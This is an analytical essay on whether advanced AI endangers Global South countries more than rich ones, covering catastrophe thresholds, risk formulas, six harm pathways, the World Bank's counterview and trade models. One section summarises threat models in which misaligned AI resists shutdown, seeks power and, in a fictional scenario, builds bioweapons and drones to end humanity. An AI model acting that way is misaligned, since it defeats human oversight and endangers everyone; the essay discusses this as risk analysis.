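# Global catastrophic risk and the unequal exposure of the Global South to AI

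## The three claims and the terms needed to test them

A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), which people use almost everywhere. A growing body of research, much of it by African scholars, examines how these systems affect countries that do not build them. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) predicts that the harm will fall disproportionately on poorer countries, which more often have weak state institutions, recurring armed conflict and economies that depend on cheap labour. The opposing view is that poorer countries have more to gain from AI than rich ones and less to fear.

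The pessimistic argument contains three claims, which are usually presented together. The first is that exposure is unequal, meaning that people in poorer countries face more likely or larger harm from advanced AI than people in the countries that build it. The second is that colonial rule and the poverty that followed it made the poorer countries easier to hurt. The third is that a real part in the global governance of AI would make these countries safer.

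Each of the three claims could be true while the others are false. A country may be badly exposed because it is small or was recently at war, regardless of its colonial history. Colonial rule may have left a country with weak institutions that AI never strains, perhaps because few people there use it. A good treaty might protect rich and poor countries alike, even if they were equally exposed to begin with. Exposure could also be unequal and colonial in origin, but a seat in the negotiations might not reduce it because the weakness lies in a country's own power grid or health service. Participation also comes in degrees, since a delegation may attend without changing the text, or win changes that make no one safer.

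In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) defend a version of the third claim without relying on the other two. They argue that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could influence whether AI causes a global catastrophe, partly because developers might train powerful models in data centres there, and partly because such countries have shaped earlier international rules. They focus on preventing a catastrophe that would hurt everyone, and leave aside the particular harms that AI may do to communities in those countries.

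### Global catastrophe and existential catastrophe

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious damage to human wellbeing on a global scale, a wording that goes back to a 2008 book edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković. According to the book's website, the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an event that killed 10,000 people or cost $10 billion would not qualify, but one that killed 10 million or cost $10 trillion would, "even if some region of the world escaped unscathed". The editors saw no need for an exact line between the two, but Baum (2009), in his review of the book, gave their definition as roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion.

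Many researchers now use a threshold of 10% of the world's population instead. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the United Nations disaster office, credit the figure to Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, set the threshold at 25%, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, and use 10% for a lesser category, "global decimation risk". They chose 25% to mark a loss without precedent, unlike a 10% loss, but acknowledge that both figures are partly arbitrary. Sundaram and Mani cite estimates that the Black Death killed more than half of the world's people, which would give a loss above 25% a precedent, though that share is closer to what historians usually give for Europe alone.

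Which events count as global catastrophes depends heavily on the threshold. Ten per cent of humanity is now more than 800 million people, eighty times the 10 million deaths in Bostrom and Ćirković's 2008 example. Covid-19 killed at least 7 million people and perhaps 20 million, so on the higher estimate it was a global catastrophe by the 2008 standard, but it fell far short of 10%. Even the 1918 influenza killed only 5.4% of the people then alive, on the highest estimate of 100 million deaths.

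Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, keep the 10% figure as shorthand but first ask whether a disaster exceeds what governments and the private sector can together control. This test measures harm against the capacity to cope with it, which becomes important when assessing harm to a single country. The numerical thresholds add up harm across the world without showing where it falls. If everyone in Nigeria, Africa's most populous country, died, the toll would be about 3% of humanity, well below the 10% threshold.

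Existential risk is the narrower term. Bostrom introduced it in 2002 for outcomes that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The philosopher Toby Ord shortened this in 2020 to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, as the forum post *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* records. Extinction clearly qualifies, but including any other outcome requires a judgment that it would be comparably bad. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) avoid the term for that reason in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*. Greaves (2023), who surveys the possible definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, grants that it is not completely clear what the notion amounts to.

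### Where the Global South begins and ends

In its broad sense, the Global South comprises the low- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. Papers define the term differently, even when they share an author. Cecil Abungu, who coordinates the ILINA Program, an AI safety research group, co-wrote both papers on Global South countries described above. The 2023 paper includes Singapore, but the 2024 paper excludes it, along with China, Hong Kong and Macau, and gives a total of more than 130 countries. NTI's *Risky Business*, a study of AI and biological weapons, assesses 141.

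Singapore has few people, but it is among the richest countries in the world per person and has unusual influence in technology policy. Including it makes the Global South look more influential and less exposed. The paper that argues for the Global South's influence includes Singapore, while the paper that argues for its exposure does not. Neither choice is unreasonable for its purpose, but readers can't simply combine the two conclusions, because they cover different sets of countries.

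### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Early work on global catastrophe tended to treat a risk and its source as the same thing, as Arnscheidt and colleagues observe: researchers studied the asteroid and paid little attention to the society it would hit. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, took a fuller formula from research on disasters:

risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

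The hazard is the source of danger, such as a pathogen, a cyberattack or a malfunctioning AI system. Vulnerability is a weakness that lets the hazard do harm, such as a thin health system or a lack of reserves. Exposure is the extent to which the hazard can reach people and systems. For example, a major earthquake threatens a city only if the city lies in an earthquake zone and its buildings or institutions would fail in a shock of that size. The formula multiplies the three factors because risk disappears when any one of them is zero. The factors have no common units, so the formula can serve as a checklist but can't produce a number.

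Liu and colleagues had two reasons for moving attention away from hazards. First, studies of past civilisations suggest that a small shock can bring down a fragile society, so a search for spectacular dangers will miss some routes to collapse. Second, they feared that a technical fix for one hazard would create a false sense of security while the underlying weaknesses remained. Law and policy can do a lot to address these weaknesses, which Liu and colleagues sort by origin. Some come with being human, while others result from a failure to act, careless action or deliberate choice. The historical claim about the Global South is also about the origin of a vulnerability.

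They also concede that a few imaginable hazards are so large that vulnerability and exposure hardly matter, such as a physics experiment that made the Earth's surroundings unliveable. A superintelligent AI pursuing human extinction might be another, but a faulty AI system in a hospital or a bank would not be, because the strength of the surrounding institutions could determine how many people it hurt.

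Malaria illustrates the formula. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu et al., 2026) describes the eradication programme that the World Health Organization began in 1955. The programme used much the same strategy everywhere and succeeded in many regions, but failed in Africa. The hazard was the same, but in Africa malaria was widespread and public health systems were too weak to treat existing cases while the money went to eradication. In 2021 malaria was still the fourth most common cause of death in Africa, and it was not among the top five on any other continent.

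In the phrase "unequal exposure", the word "exposure" has a looser meaning: the overall likelihood and size of harm, which is the whole product and not just its third factor. The distinction matters because one factor can lower a country's risk while another raises it. If few people or firms in a country use advanced AI, a faulty system can do damage in fewer places, so exposure in the strict sense is low, but the country may have no backup when something does go wrong. Some hazards need no local users, since air travel can carry an engineered pathogen into a country that has never bought an AI product. Poverty alone therefore cannot confirm or refute the first claim.

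### A $200 billion loss in Kenya and in the United Kingdom

Ireri and colleagues illustrate how much the size of an economy matters with a hypothetical catastrophe that costs $200 billion. Kenya has a GDP of about $130 billion, so the loss would be roughly 150% of its annual output. Its foreign reserves of $10 billion would run out, its currency might collapse, and it would probably need an international bailout lasting decades. The United Kingdom has a GDP of about $3.6 trillion, so the same loss would be about 6% of its annual output. Ireri and colleagues suppose that Britain would spend its $175 billion of reserves, borrow the remaining $25 billion and recover much sooner, with insurers bearing a significant part of the cost.

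Ireri and colleagues criticize the use of absolute thresholds to define catastrophe. Anthropic and OpenAI both define the disasters that their safety policies address as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Recent state laws set much lower thresholds. California's is more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and New York's is a hundred deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. For economic damage, Ireri and colleagues propose a relative threshold of 5% of a country's GDP. With their GDP figures, the thresholds compare as follows.

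| Economic threshold | São Tomé and Príncipe (GDP $822 million) | Kenya (GDP $130 billion) | United Kingdom (GDP $3.6 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion (2008 marker for a global catastrophe) | about 12,000 years of output | 77 years of output | 2.8 years of output |
| $200 billion (within the AI companies' range) | 243 years of output | 154% of GDP | 5.6% of GDP |
| $1 billion (California, New York) | 122% of GDP | 0.8% of GDP | 0.03% of GDP |
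| 5% of GDP (Ireri and colleagues) | $41 million | $6.5 billion | $180 billion |

The arithmetic supports their central point. An AI failure could cost São Tomé and Príncipe its entire annual output and still fall below even California's threshold. A developer that tested its models only for harms in the hundreds of billions of dollars would have no reason to look for a smaller failure that could ruin Kenya.

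The example is a crude comparison of risk, though, because it assumes the same loss in both countries, when a fair comparison would assume the same hazard. A cyberattack that wiped out $200 billion in Britain would almost certainly destroy far less in Kenya, where there is less to destroy, so the example doesn't show whether Kenya would lose a larger or smaller share of its GDP. It also compares damage, which may consist of assets built up over decades, with a single year's income. And it treats foreign reserves as a disaster fund, although governments hold them mainly to pay for imports and steady the currency. Britain borrows in its own currency and would not need to empty its reserves before borrowing. Reserves matter more for Kenya, because much of the machinery for rebuilding would have to come from abroad.

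The authors chose the 5% figure as a level from which recovery is likely but which still excludes lesser harms, and they accept that the exact number is debatable. By that measure, the British loss in their example is severe too. They scale monetary losses to the size of the country but not deaths, so a few thousand deaths count the same in São Tomé and Príncipe, where they would be more than 1% of the population, as in India, where they would be a tiny fraction. One could defend this by arguing that a life counts the same everywhere, but it fits poorly with an argument that severity depends on the capacity to cope.

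### Severe AI risk, and what it leaves out

These thresholds are part of how Ireri and colleagues define a severe AI risk, which is a material risk from frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) that would gravely injure or kill thousands of people or cost a country 5% of its GDP. They checked the casualty figure against recent African conflicts, including the crisis that followed Côte d'Ivoire's 2010 election, in which at least 3,000 people died over five months. Hundreds of deaths within weeks also qualify. The harm must also be sudden, and it must be one that would not have happened without the AI system. A thousand deaths spread over a decade would count as a social effect of AI, not a severe risk.

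Those conditions suit people who design safety tests, but they exclude much of what worries other writers on the subject. The first danger that Abungu and colleagues discuss in their 2024 paper is that automation could gradually remove poorer countries' advantage in cheap labour. That could impoverish millions of people without meeting any of the thresholds for a global catastrophe. Evidence for it would support the claim that exposure to harm from AI is unequal, but would leave open whether exposure to catastrophe is too.

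A disaster that ruins one country can be extremely unequal in its effects without being global, while human extinction would strike every country alike, leaving people in Nairobi with no more to lose than people in London. This tension between unequal harm and global harm runs through the whole subject. The last of the six dangers in the 2024 paper, AI that acts against human values, could lead to extinction, and to the extent that it did, the Global South would be no more exposed than anywhere else.

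Exposure to global catastrophe can be unequal only when a disaster kills or impoverishes a large share of humanity and spares the rest. Under the 2008 marker, a catastrophe can count as global even if a region escapes unscathed. Such disasters have no firm minimum scale, because local failures can spread. Arnscheidt and colleagues point to the container ship that blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021 and cost billions of dollars in lost trade, and to the air routes that can turn a local epidemic into a pandemic. A weakness in one poor country can therefore endanger rich ones, which gives them a self-interested reason to care about it.

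## Arguments that advanced AI endangers poorer countries more

The fullest case for unequal exposure is the 2024 paper by Abungu and colleagues, a publication of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. Its subject is "highly capable AI", meaning systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people and can pursue long-term goals with little supervision. In 2024 the authors expected such systems within five to ten years. Their argument has five steps:

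1. Companies will soon build highly capable AI.
2. It will reach nearly every country, whatever the governments there decide.
3. Countries in the Global South share certain vulnerabilities, such as weak institutions and recurring wars, to a greater degree than richer countries.
4. Highly capable AI will make the harm from those vulnerabilities worse.
5. Therefore, highly capable AI will harm the Global South disproportionately.

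They add that governments should try to influence the technology while companies are still developing it, because domestic defences will offer little protection. If a government blocked an AI service, people could reach it through a virtual private network, and the data centres that run it might be in another country.

Abungu and colleagues use Myanmar as an example of how fast a foreign technology can spread. Less than 1% of the population used the internet in 2011, and about 44% did by 2020. The internet brought information and business opportunities, but people also used social media to spread hate speech, which worsened existing ethnic violence. Abungu and colleagues expect AI to aggravate existing conflicts in the same way.

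There is a gap before the fifth step. "Disproportionately" implies a comparison, and rich countries have vulnerabilities of their own, including many office jobs that AI can do and banks, hospitals and power grids that depend on software. The benefits of AI might also outweigh some of the harm. Abungu and colleagues describe the dangers to the Global South in detail but don't weigh them against either of these. They set out six pathways to harm:

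| Pathway | Vulnerability | What AI would do |
|---|---|---|
| Economic decline | Reliance on cheap labour for exports | Let foreign firms automate work that they now send abroad |
| Deadlier conflict | Recurring wars | Put more destructive weapons in more hands |
| Lasting authoritarianism | Histories of repression, weak courts and civil society | Make surveillance cheap and replace soldiers who might disobey |
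| Manipulation | High trust in technology, less schooling | Hold persuasive, personal conversations |
| Cultural subordination | Cultures with less global influence | Spread Western norms through everyday tools |
| Misaligned AI | None specific to the Global South | Pursue goals that conflict with human survival |

For each pathway, it matters whether the vulnerability really is more common in the Global South, and whether AI would make it worse.

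### Trade, war and repression

Many poorer countries rely on exporting goods and services produced with cheap labour. If software can do the work of a call centre in Manila, a company in London can bring that work home and automate it. Better robots could later allow companies to do the same with factory work. Countries that lost these exports would also face worse terms of trade (the price of their exports relative to their imports). Economists have modelled this process formally.

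Reliance on cheap labour is the vulnerability most clearly specific to poorer countries, but they don't share it equally. It is greatest in countries that export work AI can do, such as India and the Philippines, which sell office services. Bangladesh sells clothes and Zambia sells copper. AI could raise the price of copper, Zambia's main export, because data centres need it.

In *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, Lechuga López and Lara (2026) describe how AI could harm people economically without automating anyone's job. They expect banks, insurers, buyers and governments to leave more decisions to AI, which will favour people whose identity, transactions and output it can verify. A street trader without records would be refused a loan, so she would do less business and generate fewer records, making the next refusal more likely. An automated economy might bypass people like her entirely, unlike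 colonial economies, which needed the labour of the people they exploited.

Lechuga López and Lara also describe a hopeful future, in which cheap expertise makes a person's location irrelevant, but they think a gradual loss of access is more plausible. They expect wealthy, well-connected people in the Global South to escape this loss, so the worst inequality could be within countries. No measurements support their hypothesis yet. Automation can also increase access, since some lenders already use phone records to assess borrowers who have never had a bank account.

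The argument about armed conflict starts from better-documented facts. Abungu and colleagues cite figures showing that Africa had about 31 conflicts involving a state in 2020 and more than 50 between non-state groups in 2017. Autonomous weapons would spare an attacker's own soldiers, which removes one political restraint on going to war, and would let small groups carry out attacks that once required an army. Tombe (2026), in *Priorities for Africa*, also describes the continent as more exposed to AI's harms, with less infrastructure and influence.

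One objection is that militias and poor governments lack the expertise and computing power to build such weapons. Abungu and colleagues reply that both can get the weapons from foreign backers, adapt commercial products or wait for prices to fall. Their reply is convincing for drones, which outside powers have reportedly supplied to the warring sides in Sudan. It is less convincing for the most capable AI models, which usually run in data centres that their owners control, although some developers release models that anyone can download.

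Wars are more common in the Global South, but it is less certain that AI would make them worse. This danger doesn't depend on how many local people use AI at work. Some African governments already use AI in drones and surveillance against insurgents. Abungu and colleagues treat this as a sign of growing danger, but the same tools could also help governments end some insurgencies sooner.

The argument that AI makes authoritarianism a greater danger in poorer countries rests partly on history. About 25 of 45 African countries experienced one-party or military rule between 1960 and 1980, and in 1977 only four Latin American countries were free of dictatorship. The paper calls it "infinitely likely" that later rulers will feel emboldened to behave as their predecessors did. That claim is far too strong, because the paper also describes a wave of democratization since the 1970s. Spain, Portugal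 and Poland also had dictatorships within living memory. The present weakness of courts, privacy laws and civil society in many countries is better evidence for the argument.

AI would give dictators a new means of repression, because machines under their control would not refuse to watch the population or fire on it, as people sometimes do. Weak institutions could either help or hinder such a ruler. A state that struggles to keep a tax register may also struggle to run mass surveillance, unless AI supplies the administrative capacity it lacks, in which case the weakest states might gain the most power over their citizens. Abungu and colleagues consider only how weak institutions increase the danger. The problem also extends beyond the Global South. Two of their examples of AI surveillance are China, which they exclude from the term, and the United States' border with Mexico.

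### Manipulation and culture

AI systems could plausibly manipulate people in any country. A system that knows a user's circumstances and talks at a natural pace can seem like a friend, and people often follow their friends' suggestions. Abungu and colleagues' claim that people in poorer countries would be easier to manipulate is weaker. They infer it from surveys about trust and figures on education.

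In the surveys, people in developing countries were more optimistic about AI and trusted it more. One study found higher trust in Brazil, China, India and South Africa than in the Global North. The paper excludes China from the Global South, which leaves three countries, and it assumes that many of the other 130 or so are similar. Higher trust also doesn't imply gullibility. A farmer who trusts a weather forecast because the last ten were right is reasoning well, and a survey of attitudes can't show whether she would keep trusting a system that had misled her.

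The education figures are also indirect evidence. Abungu and colleagues cite an adult literacy rate of 66% in sub-Saharan Africa in 2020, compared with a world average of 89%, and a study in which more educated people were less likely to believe scientific misinformation. They suggest that the same could largely be true of manipulation, but rejecting a false statement about science is a different skill from noticing manipulation in a conversation with a friendly AI system. Sub-Saharan Africa is also only part of the Global South, and in Latin America more than nine in ten adults can read.

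The two kinds of evidence may describe different people. International online surveys tend to reach educated city dwellers in poorer countries, while the literacy figures concern people with little schooling. People who cannot read are also less exposed to text chatbots, at least until voice services reach them.

Researchers could directly test whether people in the Global South are easier to manipulate by having the same AI system try to persuade people in several countries, then comparing how far they changed their minds. Abungu and colleagues cite no such experiment, and without one the idea is a rather condescending guess.

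The evidence of cultural bias is better. Developers train language models on internet text, which overrepresents some parts of the world. Researchers have found that the models' answers to psychological tests most resemble those of people in rich Western societies. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers adjust a model using people's ratings of its answers, can also introduce the raters' values. One study attributed to this step several differences between OpenAI's GPT-3 and its successor GPT-3.5 Turbo, including more secular answers.

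Underrepresentation in training data is more common in the Global South but not unique to it. There is little text in Icelandic or Welsh, but plenty in Spanish, which is spoken across much of Latin America. Local developers might correct a model's bias by training it further on local material. Abungu and colleagues doubt that this would change its "fundamental philosophical pillars", but their own example is evidence that it could. If ratings from one group of people made a model more secular, ratings from another group could presumably move it in a different direction. The main obstacles would then be money and data.

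Losing a culture is a serious harm, but like the gradual loss of export industries, it would not by itself be a global catastrophe.

### Whether present harms count as existential

Singh and Vale argue in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South* that people in the South already face dangers from AI "of equivalent magnitude and moral significance" to the existential risks that researchers predict. Their essay appeared in a series by the AI Now Institute, an American research group. They think the usual discussion of existential risk reflects the concerns of the Global North and draws limited research money away from present suffering and towards superintelligence.

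They describe three kinds of danger. The military danger comes from partly autonomous weapons, which they say Northern states mostly use against people in the South. The economic danger is that Northern companies will automate work they now send abroad, leaving workers without an income in countries with weak safety nets. They cite press reports that call centres used bots less than 10% of the time before the Covid-19 pandemic and almost 25% by early 2021. The environmental danger comes from mining for AI hardware and from electronic waste, much of which ends up in countries with lax regulation.

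Singh and Vale draw on Liu and colleagues' argument that a modest shock can bring down a fragile society. They also use Bostrom's category of "flawed realization", in which humanity reaches technological maturity in a dismally and irremediably flawed way. They propose that if avoiding a hostile superintelligence leads to ecological collapse and widespread misery, the outcome should count as a flawed realization.

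The natural reply is that this changes the meaning of "existential", which refers to humanity as a whole. An attack that destroys a village is existential for the village, but in a different sense. The claim of equal magnitude also fails if magnitude means number of deaths. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction amounts to about 8 million expected deaths, and Singh and Vale give no comparable total for present harms.

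Losing its call centres would not put a country in Bostrom's category, which requires permanent damage, because the country can recover. Environmental damage is more likely to last, but AI has so far caused only a small part of it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) cites an estimate that 200 leading digital companies account for 0.8% of the world's energy-related emissions, and AI accounts for only part of that.

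The standard definition of existential risk, however, depends on a contested value judgement. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) points out that Bostrom's original account would count a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major technological progress as an existential catastrophe, which many people would dispute. Cremer and Kemp recommend studying the likelihood of catastrophe and extinction separately from the ethical question of which futures are good or bad. One could then accept Singh and Vale's moral objection without calling a drone strike an existential risk.

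Someone could reasonably give priority to harm that is certain, present and unjust over a larger harm that may never happen, regardless of which one is called "existential". *The LLM Mirage* (2026) makes a similar case about security policy. It argues that rules based on the computing power behind a model overlook more specialized systems for weapons and surveillance, which pose an immediate danger to people in the Global South.

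### A risk that people did not choose

The sixth pathway in the 2024 paper concerns existential risk in the usual sense. It involves misaligned AI, meaning systems whose goals conflict with human values. Abungu and colleagues explain that developers can't yet specify human intentions precisely, and that human judges sometimes reward the wrong behaviour. A capable system might therefore learn harmful goals, then resist shutdown and seek power to achieve them. This could cause mass death or extinction.

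Chin traces one account of human extinction caused by AI step by step, based on a fictional scenario. A superintelligent system creates biological weapons and builds drones, and humanity dies out. The process would not depend on where anyone lived, so nothing in this account makes the outcome worse for poorer countries.

A disaster short of extinction could harm some countries more than others, but which ones would depend on how it happened. An engineered disease might kill more people where hospitals are few, whereas an attack on computer networks might do the most damage in the countries that rely on them most. Chin also describes a gradual loss of control, in which AI replaces so many workers that people can no longer afford to survive. Citizens of a country that could tax AI companies' profits would be better protected. The unequal harm would then come from the distribution of wealth,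 and it could happen even if every AI system did what its owner wanted.

Abungu and colleagues argue instead that mass deaths would be "particularly unjust" if they happened in the Global South because of technologies that countries in the Global North had developed and mainly benefited from. This argument is stronger because it works even if everyone faces the same risk. If a factory might explode, its owner and a neighbour may have the same chance of dying, but the neighbour can complain of unfairness because only the owner chose to run the factory and collects the profits.

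One complaint is that people in the Global South had little say in whether companies should take the risk of developing advanced AI, and may receive little of the benefit. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone is entitled to gain materially from advanced technology, including people who made no direct contribution to it. They treat this entitlement as separate from any right to help govern the technology or to have its risks controlled, though they think such claims are probably valid too. Sharing the profits more widely would therefore not resolve the complaint about consent.

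Most people in rich countries didn't choose the risk either. A nurse in Ohio has no more say than a nurse in Nairobi over what an AI company trains next, though the nurse in Ohio can vote for legislators who have the power to regulate the company. Cremer and Kemp would extend the complaint to the Ohio nurse too, since they think it is dangerous to give a tiny minority privileged influence over the fate of humanity.

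A harder objection is that nobody can get everyone's consent for every risk. Drivers endanger pedestrians who never agreed to it, and people usually accept this because most of them benefit from roads and traffic rules protect everyone. The same reasoning could justify the risks of AI, but only if the benefits were widely shared and people outside the AI-building countries had helped to shape the rules. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states have an obligation under international law to regulate AI.

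The argument from imposed risk gives people in poorer countries a reason to demand a say, even if a catastrophe would harm them no more than anyone else. It doesn't show that they are more likely to be harmed, or that having a say would make them safer.

### The World Bank's opposing view

Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, takes nearly the opposite position in his foreword to the Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (August 2026). He writes that developing economies generally have "more to gain—and less to fear" from AI than richer ones. He would leave worries about whether AI will destroy humanity to rich countries and have poorer ones concentrate on using it to improve millions of lives.

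Gill argues that poorer countries could gain a lot from AI because they have too few doctors, teachers and agricultural advisers. AI could make some of these experts' knowledge available through a phone call or text message. The foreword cites a tutoring system in Ghana that produced nearly a year's worth of mathematics learning for as little as $5 per student. Countries can use such tools without building data centres or training their own large models.

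Gill's greatest fear is that poorer countries will adopt AI too late. When the Industrial Revolution began, Britain was about four times as rich per person as India, and by the end of the twentieth century it was ten times as rich. India spent most of that period under British rule, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap came from adopting technology late. Gill's emphasis on practical uses also has support outside Washington. *AGI vs. AAI*, published by Tech Policy Press, reports that African policymakers at an AI summit spoke repeatedly of applications and use cases, and announced a centre in Rwanda to deploy them in health care, farming and education.

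The claim that poorer countries have less to fear rests mainly on estimates that AI could automate a much smaller share of their jobs. This is a serious answer to part of the argument about economic harm, but a country can still lose a valuable export industry that employs few of its people. Gill also acknowledges that AI could bring political repression, stealthier misinformation and dependence on foreign technology, but he doesn't compare these dangers with those in rich countries. The report's overview notes that weaker checks and balances could make developing countries more vulnerable to cyberattacks, which is close to what Abungu and colleagues argue.

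In the foreword, Gill sets aside the problem of catastrophe and asks what developing countries should do in the meantime. Gill doesn't say that the risk is small or that poorer countries would escape the consequences.

A better defence of his position would be that people with more to gain from AI should accept more risk. Suppose that someone gains *g* if advanced AI goes well and loses *l* if it causes a catastrophe, which has probability *p*. If she cares only about the average outcome, the gamble is worthwhile for her when

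(1 − *p*)*g* > *pl*, or equivalently *p* < *g* / (*g* + *l*).

A person should accept a risk of up to about 9% if the gain is a tenth as large as the loss, and up to about 1% if it is a hundredth as large. Gill believes people in poorer countries have a lot to gain, which would raise the limit for them, but the argument from imposed risk rests on the assumption that they will receive little, which would lower it.

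However, most of the gains that Gill describes don't require this gamble. He recommends adapting small models and existing tools to local needs, which doesn't depend on companies building superintelligence. A country could follow his advice on tutoring and weather forecasts while also pressing for limits on the most dangerous systems.

Poorer countries have practical reasons to leave the prevention of AI catastrophes to richer ones. A finance ministry with few AI specialists may do more good by improving schools than by studying misalignment, and the governments of countries that build frontier AI have more power over its developers. Those governments also have a strong reason to prevent human extinction, since their own citizens would die too. Their interests align less closely with those of poorer countries on disasters that rich countries could survive, such as a pandemic for which they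 had bought most of the vaccine.

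## Economic models of how AI could widen the gap between countries

Nearly all formal economic models of AI's effects on rich and poor countries show rich countries gaining more. The models differ on whether poor countries would still gain, but by less, or end up poorer than they would have been without AI.

### How labour-saving AI can make a whole country poorer

A country has a comparative advantage in whatever it can produce at a lower opportunity cost than its trading partners, meaning that it gives up less of other goods and services to produce it. When a Londoner spends an hour answering phones, London might lose an hour of accountancy. The work given up in Manila is usually less valuable, so British companies hire call-centre agents there even if Londoners would be just as good at the job. Many poorer countries have a comparative advantage in goods and services that require a lot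 of labour or natural resources.

The economists Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, argue that AI could lower the value of both. In their model of the labour case, a poor country owns nothing but unskilled labour. Its workers make simple goods, which it exports in exchange for consumer goods. Rich countries combine these imports with capital, a term that here includes their own workers' skills, so that world output is

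*Y* = *K*^α × *L*^(1 − α)

where *K* is the world's capital, *L* is its unskilled labour and α is the share of income that goes to capital. In a competitive market, the poor country's terms of trade equal the extra output from one more unit of labour, which is (1 − α)*Y*/*L*.

Korinek and Stiglitz represent a labour-saving invention as a small rise in α. Machines take over some tasks, and companies adopt them only if doing so raises output. Labour then receives a smaller share of a larger total, and it loses overall when

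*K*/*L* < e^(1/(1 − α)).

If α rises from 0.3 to 0.4 and the world has two units of capital per unit of labour, world output rises by 7%, but the poor country's terms of trade fall by 8%. Its income also falls by 8%, because it has nothing else to sell. If the world had ten units of capital per unit of labour, the same invention would raise the poor country's income by 8%, because labour would be so scarce that the increase in output would outweigh the fall in labour's share.

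Countries that own enough capital can gain even when labour loses, and Korinek and Stiglitz think China may be one of them. A government could tax the winners and compensate the losers within its own country, but no institution can transfer money on that scale when the winners and losers live in different countries. AI also tends to favour a few dominant firms, based in a few powerful countries, that sell to the whole world. The firms' owners collect rents, or profits above what a competitive market would allow, partly from customers in countries that own none of the shares.

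The loss to workers may not last. If machines make capital more profitable, people will save and invest more, and the additional capital will raise the demand for labour. In the simplest version of the model, with only capital and labour and an unchanged long-run interest rate, workers always end up better off. The loss is permanent only if something else is scarce, such as land, minerals or skilled labour, so that the gains go to those who supply it. Some inventions also increase the demand for labour from the start. Korinek and Stiglitz give the example of the microscope, which made human attention more useful instead of replacing it.

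### A call-centre country when the price halves

A hypothetical country has a GDP of $100 billion and exports of $20 billion. Half of the exports are call-centre services, with agents answering 2 billion calls a year at $5 each. The country spends the whole $20 billion on imports. Then software that can answer the same calls cuts the world price to $2.50.

If the agents answer as many calls as before, they earn $5 billion instead of $10 billion. The average price of the country's exports has fallen by a quarter, so its terms of trade have worsened by a quarter. It must buy 25% fewer imports or borrow $5 billion a year, and its real income is lower by about 5% of GDP. Other outcomes are possible, depending on who uses the software:

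| Outcome | Calls answered | Price per call | Revenue | Fees to a foreign AI company | Left in the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 2 billion | $5.00 | $10 billion | none | $10 billion |
| Same work at half the price | 2 billion | $2.50 | $5 billion | none | $5 billion |
| Foreign clients automate half the calls | 1 billion | $2.50 | $2.5 billion | none | $2.5 billion |
| Agents use AI and answer twice as many | 4 billion | $2.50 | $10 billion | $2 billion | $8 billion |

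If agents who lose their jobs find other work, the country's loss is smaller than the fall in revenue. The last row is the hopeful case, but it requires AI to double each agent's output and clients to want twice as many calls. The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) cites a study in which AI assistance raised the productivity of customer-support agents in the Philippines by 15%. A gain of that size would bring revenue back only to $5.75 billion, before any fees.

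Evidence about actual outsourcing is mixed. According to the World Bank's 2026 development report, one large freelance platform reported that jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025, especially in occupations that AI can easily replace. Other studies found that AI increased outsourcing or had no measurable effect. AI could also help exporters by cutting the cost of translation, customs paperwork and finding customers. The Bank cites a World Trade Organization estimate that AI could raise global trade by 34–37% by 2040.

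### Robots go where wages are high

In *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020) found another way for countries to drift apart, which starts with productivity instead of trade. Their model has an advanced country and a developing country. The only fundamental difference between them is total factor productivity, the output that a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Robots, which stand for AI in general, are a separate type of capital that can closely substitute for workers. A simple production function with these properties is

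*Y* = *A* × *K*^α × *V*^(1 − α)

*V* = [*L*^((σ − 1)/σ) + (*bZ*)^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

where *A* is total factor productivity, *K* is traditional capital such as buildings, *L* is labour, *Z* is the number of robots and *b* is the productivity of each robot. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily firms replace workers with robots when their relative cost changes. A value above 1 makes them close substitutes.

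The advanced country is more productive and has more traditional capital, so its wages are higher and its firms have more reason to buy robots. If σ is 2 and robots cost the same everywhere, a country with wages four times as high will have 16 times as many robots per worker. Better robots then raise output most where there are already many of them. If traditional capital earns a third of all income in both countries, and robots earn 2% of all income in the developing country, robots would earn about 7% in the advanced country. A 10% improvement in robots would then immediately raise output by about 0.7% in the advanced country but only 0.2% in the developing one.

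Investment then widens the gap. If money can cross borders, it flows to the advanced country, where robots are most profitable, and the developing country's GDP falls for a time. Its income falls somewhat less than its GDP, because savers who invest abroad still earn a return. In an extended version of the model, robots replace only unskilled workers. The country with relatively more unskilled labour may then suffer a permanent fall in its terms of trade, and therefore in its GDP, as in the model by Korinek and Stiglitz.

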